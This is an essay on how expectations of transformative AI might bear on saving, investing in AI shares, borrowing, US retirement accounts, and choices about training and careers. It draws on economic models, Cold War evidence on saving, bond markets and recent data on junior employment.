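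Maresca took the probabilities of AI's arrival from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows interest rates in the model's first year.

| Link between wealth and AI labour | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
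| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Very strong (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Having any such link accounts for most of the rise, and strengthening it adds fairly little. Interest rates go up because only capital brings a claim on AI labour, and households that lend their money instead of using it to hold capital want compensation for giving up that claim. But the ordinary return on capital falls, because people accumulate so much of it.

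With a proportional link, households start by saving about 80% of national income, which Maresca calls extreme. Without the link, they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. So under the same forecasts, the model implies that people should run down their wealth if they will all share in AI's income, but save most of their income if AI's income will go to people in proportion to the wealth they already have. Musk's advice fits the case where everyone shares the income, and Todd's fits the case where it depends on wealth.

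All this saving gives no household an advantage over the others. They are identical, so they all save the same amount and each gets the share of AI labour it would have had anyway. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not holding back, even though everyone would be better off if all did.

The bookkeeper's situation is different because most of her neighbours don't expect transformative AI and aren't saving for it. If wealth determines who gets AI's income, she could gain on them by saving now. But she would also be competing with people who start with far more, and her share would be small if shares rise more than proportionally with wealth. Maresca also leaves out the risk of extinction, which would lower the value of any claim on the future. He assumes that wealth would turn into control of AI through markets or politics but doesn't explain how, so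 his results are a reason to save more only for someone who finds that assumption likely. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an equal income would remove most of the link between people's wealth and their share of AI's income.

### AI shares as insurance

If AI displaces the bookkeeper, some companies will probably be making a lot of money from it, and she could own shares in them. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) works out what such shares would be worth as insurance. Andrew Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from his outline. In a preface he wrote himself, he warns that the result about when households would want to block AI development is incorrect as written. The share prices discussed here don't depend on that result.

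In the model there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI, the singularity of the title. When the leap happens, total spending in the economy rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household has 25% less to spend. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow, AI companies' dividends multiply by 3.2, while those of other companies rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money.

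AI shares are only partial insurance, because the public can't buy some of the companies that would gain. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity privately, and other companies don't exist yet. If households could buy equity in all of these companies, they could protect themselves fully and would have little reason to pay extra for AI shares.

As it is, households pay extra for AI shares as insurance against a leap. With a 1% yearly chance of a leap and no risk of extinction, an AI share costs 26.5 times its yearly dividend and any other share costs 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. A risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, because households that die can't use the shares. If one leap in five would end in extinction, the price at a 1% chance of a leap falls to 20.5 times the dividend for AI shares and 12.0 times for others.

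These prices depend on the household being very averse to losses. With Chen's figure for this aversion, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to a household that loses a quarter of its spending. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the dollar would become only a third more valuable.

They also show that buyers pay for this protection. With a 1% chance of the leap and no risk of extinction, a dollar spent on AI shares earns half as much in dividends as a dollar spent on other shares until the leap, and about a third more if it comes. Once everyone else has bought AI shares for the same reason, a new buyer gets fairly weak insurance at a high price.

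Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* warns that moving savings into AI shares could be disastrous if AGI never arrives or is too expensive to use. That would be a real loss, but the bookkeeper would probably still have her job, and people buy fire insurance knowing that their house will probably not burn down. A more serious problem is that AI could take her job and her shares could fall anyway, because she picked the wrong companies or because competition passed the gains on to customers.

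How much she should put into AI shares depends heavily on the size of that risk. Suppose she is the worker who saves a sixth of her pay, and she can keep her savings in cash or in AI shares. If the shares are certain to triple when she is displaced and to halve when she keeps her job, she should put all her savings into them, even though they lose about 19% on average in the cases where money still matters. If they are instead as likely to halve as to triple when she is displaced, she should put in only about 15%. These figures are invented, but someone who isn't sure that her shares will do well when she does badly should clearly buy far fewer of them. A broad index fund already includes the large AI companies and doesn't require her to pick the winners.

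Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds, because buying shares in AI companies tends to give them more money and ambition, which speeds up what he fears. He makes an exception for a few giant companies with so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend. A person with a few thousand dollars would have only a tiny effect on any company, but she would also gain very little by choosing AI shares over an index fund.

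### Borrowing against the end of the world

The risk of a catastrophe can be a reason to borrow, but the benefit may be small. People who predict catastrophe often hear that if they meant it, they would borrow as much as possible and never expect to repay it. In the table on displacement, a worker whose only risk was that money would become useless had a 20% chance of never having to repay. Her best loan, free of interest, was a ninth of her pay, and it benefited her no more than a 1.1% rise in her present spending would have.

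A realistic interest rate would wipe out even that. Suppose she borrows for fifteen years and repays everything at the end. With a 20% chance that the debt never matters, she gains only if the interest rate, after inflation, is below about 1.5% a year. At 5%, that chance would have to be above 52% for her to gain. She should compare the interest rate with the hazard rate, which is the chance in each year that money stops mattering, given that it hasn't yet. Few people could defend a hazard rate as high as the interest rate on a credit card.

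Mowshowitz argues that someone who borrows until 2033 and intends to repay if the world is still there has to start preparing to repay now, so she has hardly any more to spend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, thinks that AGI could come very soon, is close to inevitable by 2050, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Mowshowitz argues that even someone who believed all of that would have a good chance of being alive when the debt was due. He would make an exception for a person who was very confident about both the speed and the size of the change, and who had an unusually good use for the money.

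The possibility of displacement strengthens the case against debt. If the bookkeeper loses her income, she will still owe the payments, and she may have to sell what she owns at a bad time. A loan benefits her in a catastrophe and is easy to repay in abundance, but it leaves her considerably worse off if she is displaced, which is the outcome she can do most to prepare for.

Todd is more favourable to debt, and suggests that long-term borrowing at a fixed rate may pay during a boom caused by AI. On Maresca's figures, if she fixed a loan at 5% and interest rates then rose to 10%, she could lend the money out at 10% and keep the difference. She would have to hold the money in something safe and keep up her payments until rates rose. Mowshowitz doubts that a borrower should rely on investors noticing the boom in time.

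He does accept a mortgage. It usually has lower interest than other loans and often has tax advantages, and the borrower gets a house she can live in or sell. But a house also ties up her savings and keeps her in one place, so he advises asking how hard the purchase would be to undo. A mortgage is reasonable for the bookkeeper if she would have wanted the house anyway and could pay for it for about a year without her salary.

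### Money she can reach before retirement

Many countries give tax advantages to people who lock their savings away until they are old. A person who expects AI to change everything in ten years may not want to lock up money for thirty. A contributor to an online forum who has met people with this worry thinks it often misleads them, at least in the United States, because the money is easier to reach than they suppose. The details that follow are American, so readers elsewhere would need to check their own country's rules.

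Many American employers offer a retirement savings account called a 401(k). With a traditional 401(k), a person pays income tax on withdrawals instead of contributions. With a Roth 401(k), she pays the tax on contributions and normally owes nothing on withdrawals after age 59½. If she takes money out of a traditional account early, she generally pays a 10% penalty on top of the income tax. After enough years of untaxed growth, the tax saved can outweigh the penalty, as Mowshowitz also points out.

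Using the account makes especially good sense if her employer contributes. Suppose her employer adds 50 cents to each dollar she saves in a traditional account. If she later withdraws the $1.50 and pays the penalty, she has $1.35 left before income tax, which she would also have owed on the dollar if she had taken it as wages. Her employer may not let her withdraw the money while she still works there, but that restriction would end if she were displaced.

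Retirement accounts also have legal protection that ordinary savings lack. Creditors generally can't take the money if she goes bankrupt, up to a high limit, and officials often don't count it when deciding whether she is poor enough for public help. These protections matter most to someone who has lost her income, so the accounts are useful if AI displaces her as well as in retirement.

A reader objected to this argument's use of the Roth account as its example. A saver who withdraws from a Roth account early can get back her contributions without tax or penalty, after moving the money to a suitable individual account. But she generally owes income tax and a penalty on any growth. In the highest federal tax bracket, these total 47% of the growth, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account. The objection is strongest for someone who expects AI shares to multiply her savings, because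 nearly all of her money would then be growth.

The contributor replied with an example in which a person pays 24% tax on income and 15% on investment gains. She sets aside $100,000 of pre-tax earnings, her investments grow to 2.6 times their value, and she needs $152,000 before she is 59½. With a traditional account that she converts to a Roth account five years before she needs the money, she would have $46,000 left over. She would have about $16,000 left after tax with an ordinary account, and about $7,000 with a Roth account from the start. So if she needs nearly everything early, the traditional account is best and the Roth account is worst, though not by very much at these tax rates.

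The bookkeeper's choice of account therefore depends less on what happens with AI than it first appears. If she lives in the United States, she could take whatever her employer contributes, prefer a traditional account for money she may want before age 59½, and keep several months' spending in an ordinary savings account that allows same-day withdrawals.

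## What savers and markets have done under fear of catastrophe

The bookkeeper might compare this advice with what people do. If her most worried friends still pay into their pensions, she may suspect that they don't believe what they tell her. If professional investors lend money for thirty years at ordinary rates, she may wonder whether the alarmed forecasters are wrong. People lived for decades with a similar risk, nuclear war, and economists have studied how that threat affected their saving.

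### Saving in the Cold War

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that Americans saved less when they thought a catastrophic war was more likely, because they expected to have less time to enjoy the money. He added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for explaining the national saving rate, and found that saving was lower when the perceived threat was greater. One of his measures was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown.

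The Doomsday Clock is a rough guide to public fear. The editors moved it only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, and they kept it unchanged during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. With so few changes, anything else that shifted at about the same times, such as inflation or the generosity of state pensions, could produce the same pattern.

Polls measure public fear more directly. In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller examined about 200 occasions since 1944 when pollsters asked Americans whether they expected a world war. He found that the answers moved with Cold War events, but also that expectations differed with education and were correlated with other perceptions. Educated people tend to earn and save more, so a link between fear and saving could partly reflect education.

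*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen countries and found the same pattern, with lower saving where more people feared war. But countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and age structure, and in a sample of only nineteen, two or three unusual cases can greatly affect the result.

The best evidence concerns individuals. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. Their saving had also worsened compared with other people's, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These links remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

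The result on plans is useful because it compares what each person plans to save with what she saves now. A gloomy or impatient person may always save little, but that doesn't explain why she would plan to save less than she does now. A recent event could still explain both the plan and the fear. A recession began in the United States in July 1990 and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, so by October somebody who had just lost overtime pay might well have been gloomier about war too.

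The earlier model of retirement saving gives an idea of how large an effect to expect. Suppose the worker who would normally save 20% of her pay sees a 50% chance of a world war before she retires, and a 50% chance that such a war would leave her dead or her savings worthless. By her estimate, she has a 75% chance of needing the money, so she should save about 16%. Russett and Slemrod report that in Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought a world war within ten years was at least 50% likely fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the 23% of Americans who account for that fall had lost the fear entirely and raised their saving from 16% to 20%, the national saving rate would have risen by about one percentage point.

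On official figures, American households saved roughly 10% of their after-tax income in 1983, 8% in 1989 and 5% in 2000. Saving fell even though the Soviet Union had collapsed by 2000, which should have made people less afraid of war and more willing to save. Rising share and house prices probably account for much of the fall, and saving might have fallen further if people had still been afraid. But fear of war can't have been one of the main influences on national saving in those years. Frightened people probably saved somewhat less, as the model recommends, but we can't tell from these correlations whether they cut back by a sensible amount.

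### The pensions at RAND

According to a popular story, some people went much further. The RAND Corporation is a think tank that helped the US military plan for nuclear war. Mowshowitz writes, without giving a source, that its employees "famously did not contribute to their retirement accounts" because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them.

The story may go back to one man, Daniel Ellsberg, who became an analyst at RAND in 1959 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn’t Get to*, which reprints a 2017 magazine profile, Ellsberg writes in his book *The Doomsday Machine* that he and his colleagues thought they were "working to save the world". He doubted so strongly that they would succeed that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement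 plan. This is first-hand evidence about Ellsberg's own pension, but no first-hand account has come to light of RAND's staff in general doing the same.

Ellsberg's colleagues shared his fear. In *Extended Biography*, he recalls that they all believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that made a surprise attack harder to deter. He now calls this a delusion. But studying how the United States controlled its own weapons gave him other reasons to worry. Travelling around Asia for the Defense Department, he concluded that officers there might, in several plausible situations, feel entitled to launch a nuclear attack without the president's order. The safeguards meant to stop them were easy to bypass.

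Ellsberg died in 2023 at the age of 92, so he could have drawn a pension for more than twenty-five years. That doesn't show that he chose badly in 1959, when he was 28. If he put the chance of a fatal war at 1% a year, he had a 69% chance of avoiding one until he was 65, and on the model above he should have saved about 15% of his pay instead of 20%. At 5% a year, his chance of avoiding one falls to 15%, and he should have saved a little under 4%. Even then, he should have saved something, and a generous employer's plan was a good place for it. Paying in nothing made sense only for someone who was nearly certain of war or had money elsewhere.

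Mowshowitz is more sympathetic, and thinks the RAND view was perhaps "not so crazy" given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But as with failed prophecies of doom, only survivors can look back, and because there was no nuclear war, the only mistake anyone can now regret is having saved too little.

### What people worried about AI do with their money

A similar story circulates about AI researchers. At a London party in 2022, a man who worked on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) told another guest that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Like the RAND story, this is one person's account of a whole staff, but this person worked there.

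The guest published an account of the conversation, and several readers who also worried about AI replied that they were still paying into their pensions. One suggested that people who work on preventing catastrophe should think of a pension as a performance bonus, since they will collect it only if the work goes well. Another had come to regret every contribution after a week in early 2024 when Google and OpenAI both showed impressive new systems. His middle estimate for the arrival of advanced AI had moved only a little, but he no longer gave much weight to very late dates. Those dates matter most for a pension, because a person needs one mainly if several decades pass without upheaval.

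CyrilB (2025), in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, quoted a post saying that AI might kill the writer and everyone he loved pretty soon, and asked readers of an effective altruism forum whether they believed this and lived as if they did. Only three people answered. One used short timelines when deciding how to help others, but otherwise tried to stay sane and get through each day. A university teacher thought the risk was high but carried on as before, because he loved his family and his job and felt no need to do more. His parents also own four houses in a Swedish forest as a fallback. The third thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years, even with mass unemployment on the way, because it would take time to get from a capable AI to the loss of most jobs.

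Some people did change course, including Cate Hall, whom Mowshowitz remembers living as if there would be no normal future. Hall now readily admits that her beliefs made little sense, and her account is easier to believe because she had nothing to gain by admitting it. Mowshowitz also mentions Astrid Wilde's report of dozens of similar cases. But nobody counted the people who held the same beliefs at the time and kept their jobs and savings, so we can't tell how often such beliefs lead to ruinous decisions. Mowshowitz concludes that someone who was that confident and turned out wrong should ask how she became so confident, and whether her actions made sense even given her beliefs.

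Acting early on a frightening forecast can also turn out well. The guest at the London party had a housemate who read online rationality forums and began stockpiling tinned soup in early 2020, a few weeks before the first lockdown, while the others rolled their eyes. If he had been wrong about the virus, he could still have eaten the soup, whereas a person who gives up a career because of a false alarm may never get it back.

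Savings rates are weak evidence of how worried the bookkeeper's friends are. Under the model used for Ellsberg, someone with a 95% chance of needing her savings should save about 19% of her pay, and someone with a 70% chance should save about 15%. The second person is six times as likely to find her savings useless, yet she should save only about four percentage points less. That gap could easily disappear if either of them has a partner to support or an employer who adds to her contributions.

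Mowshowitz thinks it is fair to ask people who say the world will definitely end very soon why they haven't borrowed all they can. He considers it a trick when critics ask this of people who say only that the world might end and that nobody knows when. He also warns against ignoring a disaster because no one will stake their life savings on it, and against wrecking one's finances just to satisfy such critics.

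### What interest rates should do

Some economists think interest rates measure belief better than what friends do with their pensions, because bond investors have fewer reasons for their choices. In *AGI and the EMH*, an essay from January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to make people rich or to kill them. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) Rates were not high, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

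The argument concerns real rates, meaning rates after inflation. A lender gives up $100 of spending now for a larger sum later. If she thinks there is a 2% chance each year that she won't be alive to receive it, she needs about 2% more interest a year. If she expects to be 3% richer next year, an extra dollar will do her about 3% less good then, so she needs about 3% more for that reason too. The same expectations make borrowers keener to borrow. Fewer lenders and more borrowers push the rate up until, roughly,

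r = ρ + x + γ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is plain impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the yearly growth in what people spend. γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and equals 1 on the logarithmic scale used for the savings examples. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.5%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 4.5%. If there were no such risk and people were sure of the 30% growth that Maresca assumes after AI arrives, the rate would be 31%.

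Nobody is sure of anything like that, so suppose there is only some chance that, by the time a bond pays out, its owner will be dead or so rich that the money makes no difference. The table shows roughly how many percentage points this would add to the yearly interest rate.

| Chance that the payment will be worthless to its owner | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
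| 20% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 2.3 |

A small risk of catastrophe would barely change interest rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the rate on a bond maturing that year. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade would add at least one percentage point to the ten-year rate. Interest rates at ordinary levels are therefore evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but they are almost no help in judging the moderate ones.

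### What rates have done

At the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, the real rate on thirty-year US government bonds was about 1.6%. Through most of 2025 it was around 2.5%. By the table's arithmetic, a new 24% chance of extinction or abundance would produce that rise of 0.9 points. But the rate had risen even more during 2022, from below zero in March, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation and few investors were thinking about AI. Government borrowing and central banks' sales of bonds can also raise long-term rates, so AI isn't needed to explain a rise of this size.

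Cold War interest rates are easy to misread. At the end of 1983, when half of Americans thought a world war fairly likely, the ten-year US government bond paid almost 12%. At the end of 1989 it paid about 8%. Rates fell along with fear, as the formula predicts, but most economists would explain the fall without mentioning war. Although inflation was between 3% and 5% in both years, investors in 1983 still remembered the inflation of the 1970s and worried that it would return.

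To separate the influence of AI from other influences, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at the days around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Long-term yields, the returns investors can expect on long bonds at current prices, typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and company bonds.

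That is the opposite of what we would expect if each release had made investors take extinction or abundance more seriously. According to the formula, investors either came to expect slower growth in what people can spend or came to think the extreme outcomes less likely. The first would fit a fear of displacement, since people who expect to be poorer want to save more, which lowers interest rates. The second could have happened even when a system impressed the public, because its release could still have reassured investors who had expected a bigger leap.

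The sample is small, though, and AI releases can coincide with other events that move yields. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, while frightened investors were rushing into government bonds and driving yields down. A method that compares yields before and after a release can't easily separate the effect of the release from that of the bank failure, and with so few releases, a couple of such weeks could change the results a good deal.

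### Disbelief, inattention or no way to profit

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish take ordinary interest rates as a sign that investors have thought about transformative AI and don't expect it soon. Their best argument is that anyone who knew the market was wrong could make a lot of money. If the real rate on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2.5% to 4.5%, its price would fall by about 44%. Someone who had borrowed such bonds and sold them could then buy them back for little more than half the price. Professional investors therefore have good reason to study the question.

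Perhaps investors haven't studied the forecasts of very fast growth from AI. They have noticed AI, as shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, rose more than tenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. But a person can expect Nvidia to sell many chips without expecting the economy to grow by 30% a year. Traders of thirty-year bonds mostly think about inflation, central banks and government debt, and a forecast about a superhuman AI researcher is far from their usual work. However, the forecasts are public, and a hedge fund needs only a few employees to read them.

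The objection about profit seems stronger. Winnings from a bet on higher interest rates would be useless in a catastrophe and would hardly matter in abundance. The bet is worthwhile only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money, and Mowshowitz doubts that they will. He also points out that an ordinary person can borrow only a limited amount and has few good ways to do it. An investor who bets against bonds for ten years has to keep paying the interest on them, and may run out of money before anyone agrees with him. The people who already expect catastrophe or abundance could not move prices on their own either. If 100,000 of them each bet $100,000 against US government bonds, they would be betting $10 billion in a market of nearly $30 trillion.

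Investors who expect upheaval might still leave interest rates about where they are if they disagree about what kind it will be. Fear of displacement would push rates down, while expectations of other kinds of upheaval would push them up. A low rate could therefore result from general indifference or from strong beliefs that cancel out.

So the bookkeeper can treat calm bond markets as weak evidence against upheaval. Suppose rates would look ordinary today with probability 0.95 if no upheaval is coming in the next fifteen years, and still with probability 0.7 if one is, since investors may be inattentive or unable to profit. If she hasn't already taken interest rates into account, her credence in upheaval should fall from 0.2 to about 0.16, and she keeps to the ordinary plan. The more worried bookkeeper, who starts at 0.4, would fall to 0.33, just below her threshold of one third. She would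 be unwise to drop the adapted plan over such a small margin, because it depends on two probabilities that nobody has measured.

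## Study, career and children

If the bookkeeper pays too little into her pension this year, she can pay in more next year. She can't get back five years of study, and she gains nothing from them until she finishes. The date when AI might end ordinary careers therefore matters more to her choice of training than to her saving.

### Five years of training

Suppose she earns $50,000 a year as a bookkeeper and could give that up to study full-time for five years, with no fees, then work for thirty years at a higher salary. If nothing interrupts either career, and ignoring interest, the extra pay over those thirty years has to make up for the five years without pay. Her new salary would have to be at least one sixth, or about 17%, higher than her present one.

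Now add a hazard rate h, here the yearly chance of an event that would end both careers, such as human extinction or AI taking over all paid work. The chance that both careers still exist in year t is (1 − h)^t. The expected number of years at the higher salary is

(1 − h)^6 + (1 − h)^7 + … + (1 − h)^35,

and the expected number of years' pay she gives up is

(1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + … + (1 − h)^5.

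Dividing the years given up by the years gained gives the smallest rise that makes the training worthwhile.

| Hazard rate | Chance that the event comes before she finishes | Expected years at the higher salary | Expected years of pay given up | Smallest worthwhile rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 17% ($8,300 a year) |
| 5% | 23% | 11.5 | 4.3 | 37% ($18,600) |
| 10% | 41% | 5.1 | 3.7 | 72% ($36,200) |

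Much of the loss comes after the training. At a risk of 10% a year, she has a 59% chance of finishing, and if she does, she can expect fewer than nine years at the higher salary.

Her own estimate of the chance of upheaval is 0.2 over fifteen years, or about 1.5% a year. At that rate she needs a rise of 21%. The more worried bookkeeper, who starts at 0.4, needs 29%.

The higher rates in the table are more extreme than they look. Someone who assumes 10% a year indefinitely gives ordinary careers only a 2.5% chance of lasting another thirty-five years. But a person can have very early timelines and still think that AI might stall. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will end all careers within five years and a 50% chance that it won't do so during her working life. She can then expect an average of fifteen years at the higher salary, and a rise of 33% would certainly be enough.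 Her views about later decades affect the value of a long training at least as much as her views about the next few years.

### Training as protection

AI might instead displace bookkeepers but not workers in the new occupation. An untrained bookkeeper would then lose her income, so the training would gain her a full salary rather than just a rise. The next table adds this risk to the hazard rate for the event that ends both careers, assuming that a displaced bookkeeper earns nothing and that the new job is safe from displacement. A negative figure means she could take a pay cut of that size in the new job and still break even.

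| Hazard rate for both careers | No risk of displacement | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | −17% | −47% |
| 5% | 37% | 7% | −22% |
| 10% | 72% | 45% | 15% |

Both assumptions favour the training. Suppose each risk is 5% a year. If a displaced bookkeeper could find other work at half her old pay, she would need a rise of 8% for the training to be worthwhile. If AI displaced people in the new occupation at the same time as bookkeepers, she would need a rise of 70%. Checking whether the new occupation is really safer therefore deserves more of her effort than refining her estimate of the hazard rate.

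### What has happened to junior jobs

Payroll records give some idea of which workers AI has affected so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used data from ADP, an American payroll company, on firms it served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

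The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap.

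The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. That is fairly good news for a 35-year-old bookkeeper who already has a job. It is less good if she retrains, because she would be looking for a first job in a new field at 40. The study groups people by age, so it doesn't show how older beginners have fared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand it whole tasks, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible reason is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from practice, which older workers have more of.

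In their summary of the study, they stress that these patterns don't show how much AI caused. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9.1 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may hurt them because it is good at what graduates learn, and either would produce these figures.

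Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for changes in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. It compared changes in junior hiring across occupations, regions and firms with high and low exposure to AI or remote work. Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home too. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

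Their explanation is plausible because beginners need supervision and learn by watching senior colleagues, as The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains. The timing also fits, since junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to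 remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work alone, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their gap shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. On timing, they reply that the relative position of young workers in exposed jobs was back at about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since fallen below it. Some of the disagreement may arise because Lambert and Schindler look at new hires and advertisements up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count everyone employed at a set of American firms up to mid-2026. Nobody has shown that this difference explains all of it.

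Other figures suggest that AI is not the main cause of young people's job troubles overall. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years both among young graduates and among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to do work exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that graduates had been losing ground since early 2021, while only 3.7% of American firms said they used AI as late as September 2023. AI may still have reduced hiring in particular occupations.

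A young person doesn't have to settle whether remote work or AI is to blame before looking for work. If it's remote work, she should prefer a first job where she sits beside experienced people. That kind of job is probably also the best place to pick up the practical knowledge that AI replaces less easily, which is what she should look for if AI is to blame.

### Choosing skills that may not last

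Benjamin Todd thinks that any unemployment from AI will come later than people expect. In a May 2026 interview (summarised in Qureshi, 2026), he argued that automating part of a job often raises both pay and employment. Radiologists in the United States now earn around $500,000 a year on average, despite long-standing predictions that AI would replace them. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could do 20% more work, and hospitals might want to hire more of them.

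This may not last. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and the total number of bank tellers rose for twenty years. It fell when people began to bank on their phones. Todd expects many jobs to rise and fall in a similar way, and advises people to move towards those where the fall will come later. He favours skills that are hard for AI, such as complicated physical work, dealing with people and judgement in messy situations, and work that society could use far more of, such as healthcare. He contrasts this with filing tax returns, a job close to bookkeeping, because nobody wants more than one return a year.

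The bookkeeper has a reason to prefer short courses if she expects to have to move more than once. At a 10% hazard rate, a one-year course that raises her pay for thirty years is worthwhile if the rise is at least 12%, while a five-year course needs a rise of 72%. Per year of study, the long course has to raise her pay by about a quarter more than the short one. With no hazard, the required rise per year of study would be the same for both.

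Todd does not think a student who could become a consultant should become a plumber instead, because consultants earn much more now. Suppose consultants earn 100 and plumbers 60, and consultants' pay falls by 5% a year while plumbers' rises by 2%. The plumber will earn more each year after about seven years, but will take about sixteen to catch up in total earnings. These invented figures leave out the years of university, when the plumber would already be earning, and the plumber would catch up sooner if office work suddenly collapsed. Todd suggests that the student first look for office work that depends on managing or dealing with people. Someone already torn between university and a trade has more reason to choose the trade than before AI.

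Mowshowitz also advises against quitting a job because of AI, though he would take AI into account when choosing a new one. Writing in 2023, he said that all the earlier predictions about which jobs AI would take looked wrong. He recommended staying healthy and flexible, getting ahead of others at using AI, and being mentally ready to change course. He also recommended learning to code, because if AI wiped out the demand for programmers, people would have worse things to worry about. Young programmers have since had an especially hard time finding work, but nothing worse has happened to most of them. That is a good reason to stay flexible, as he advised, and not to rely on anyone's list of safe skills.

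### Leaving university early

A student who expects AI to end ordinary careers might wonder whether to finish her degree. The years she has already spent don't matter to the decision, because she can't get them back. The table below repeats the training calculation for different amounts of remaining study. It shows the smallest pay rise that would make finishing worthwhile, as a share of what each remaining year costs her in fees and lost pay.

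| Years left | No hazard | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 37% | 72% |
| 3 | 10% | 21% | 39% |
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 12% |

A student with one year to go should finish even on very alarming assumptions, unless the degree would hardly raise her pay or she has an exceptional offer that she can't postpone. Leaving is easier to defend if most of the course is still ahead of her, but she would then be looking for a junior job without a degree while firms are hiring fewer young people for much of the work she might apply for. If her university allows a leave of absence, she can try a job for a year and return if she was wrong, which is much safer than withdrawing. She can also change subject. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures how exposed a subject is by listing the jobs its recent graduates took before generative AI spread and rating how much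 of that work AI could affect. A student could do a rough version of this for her own course in an afternoon.

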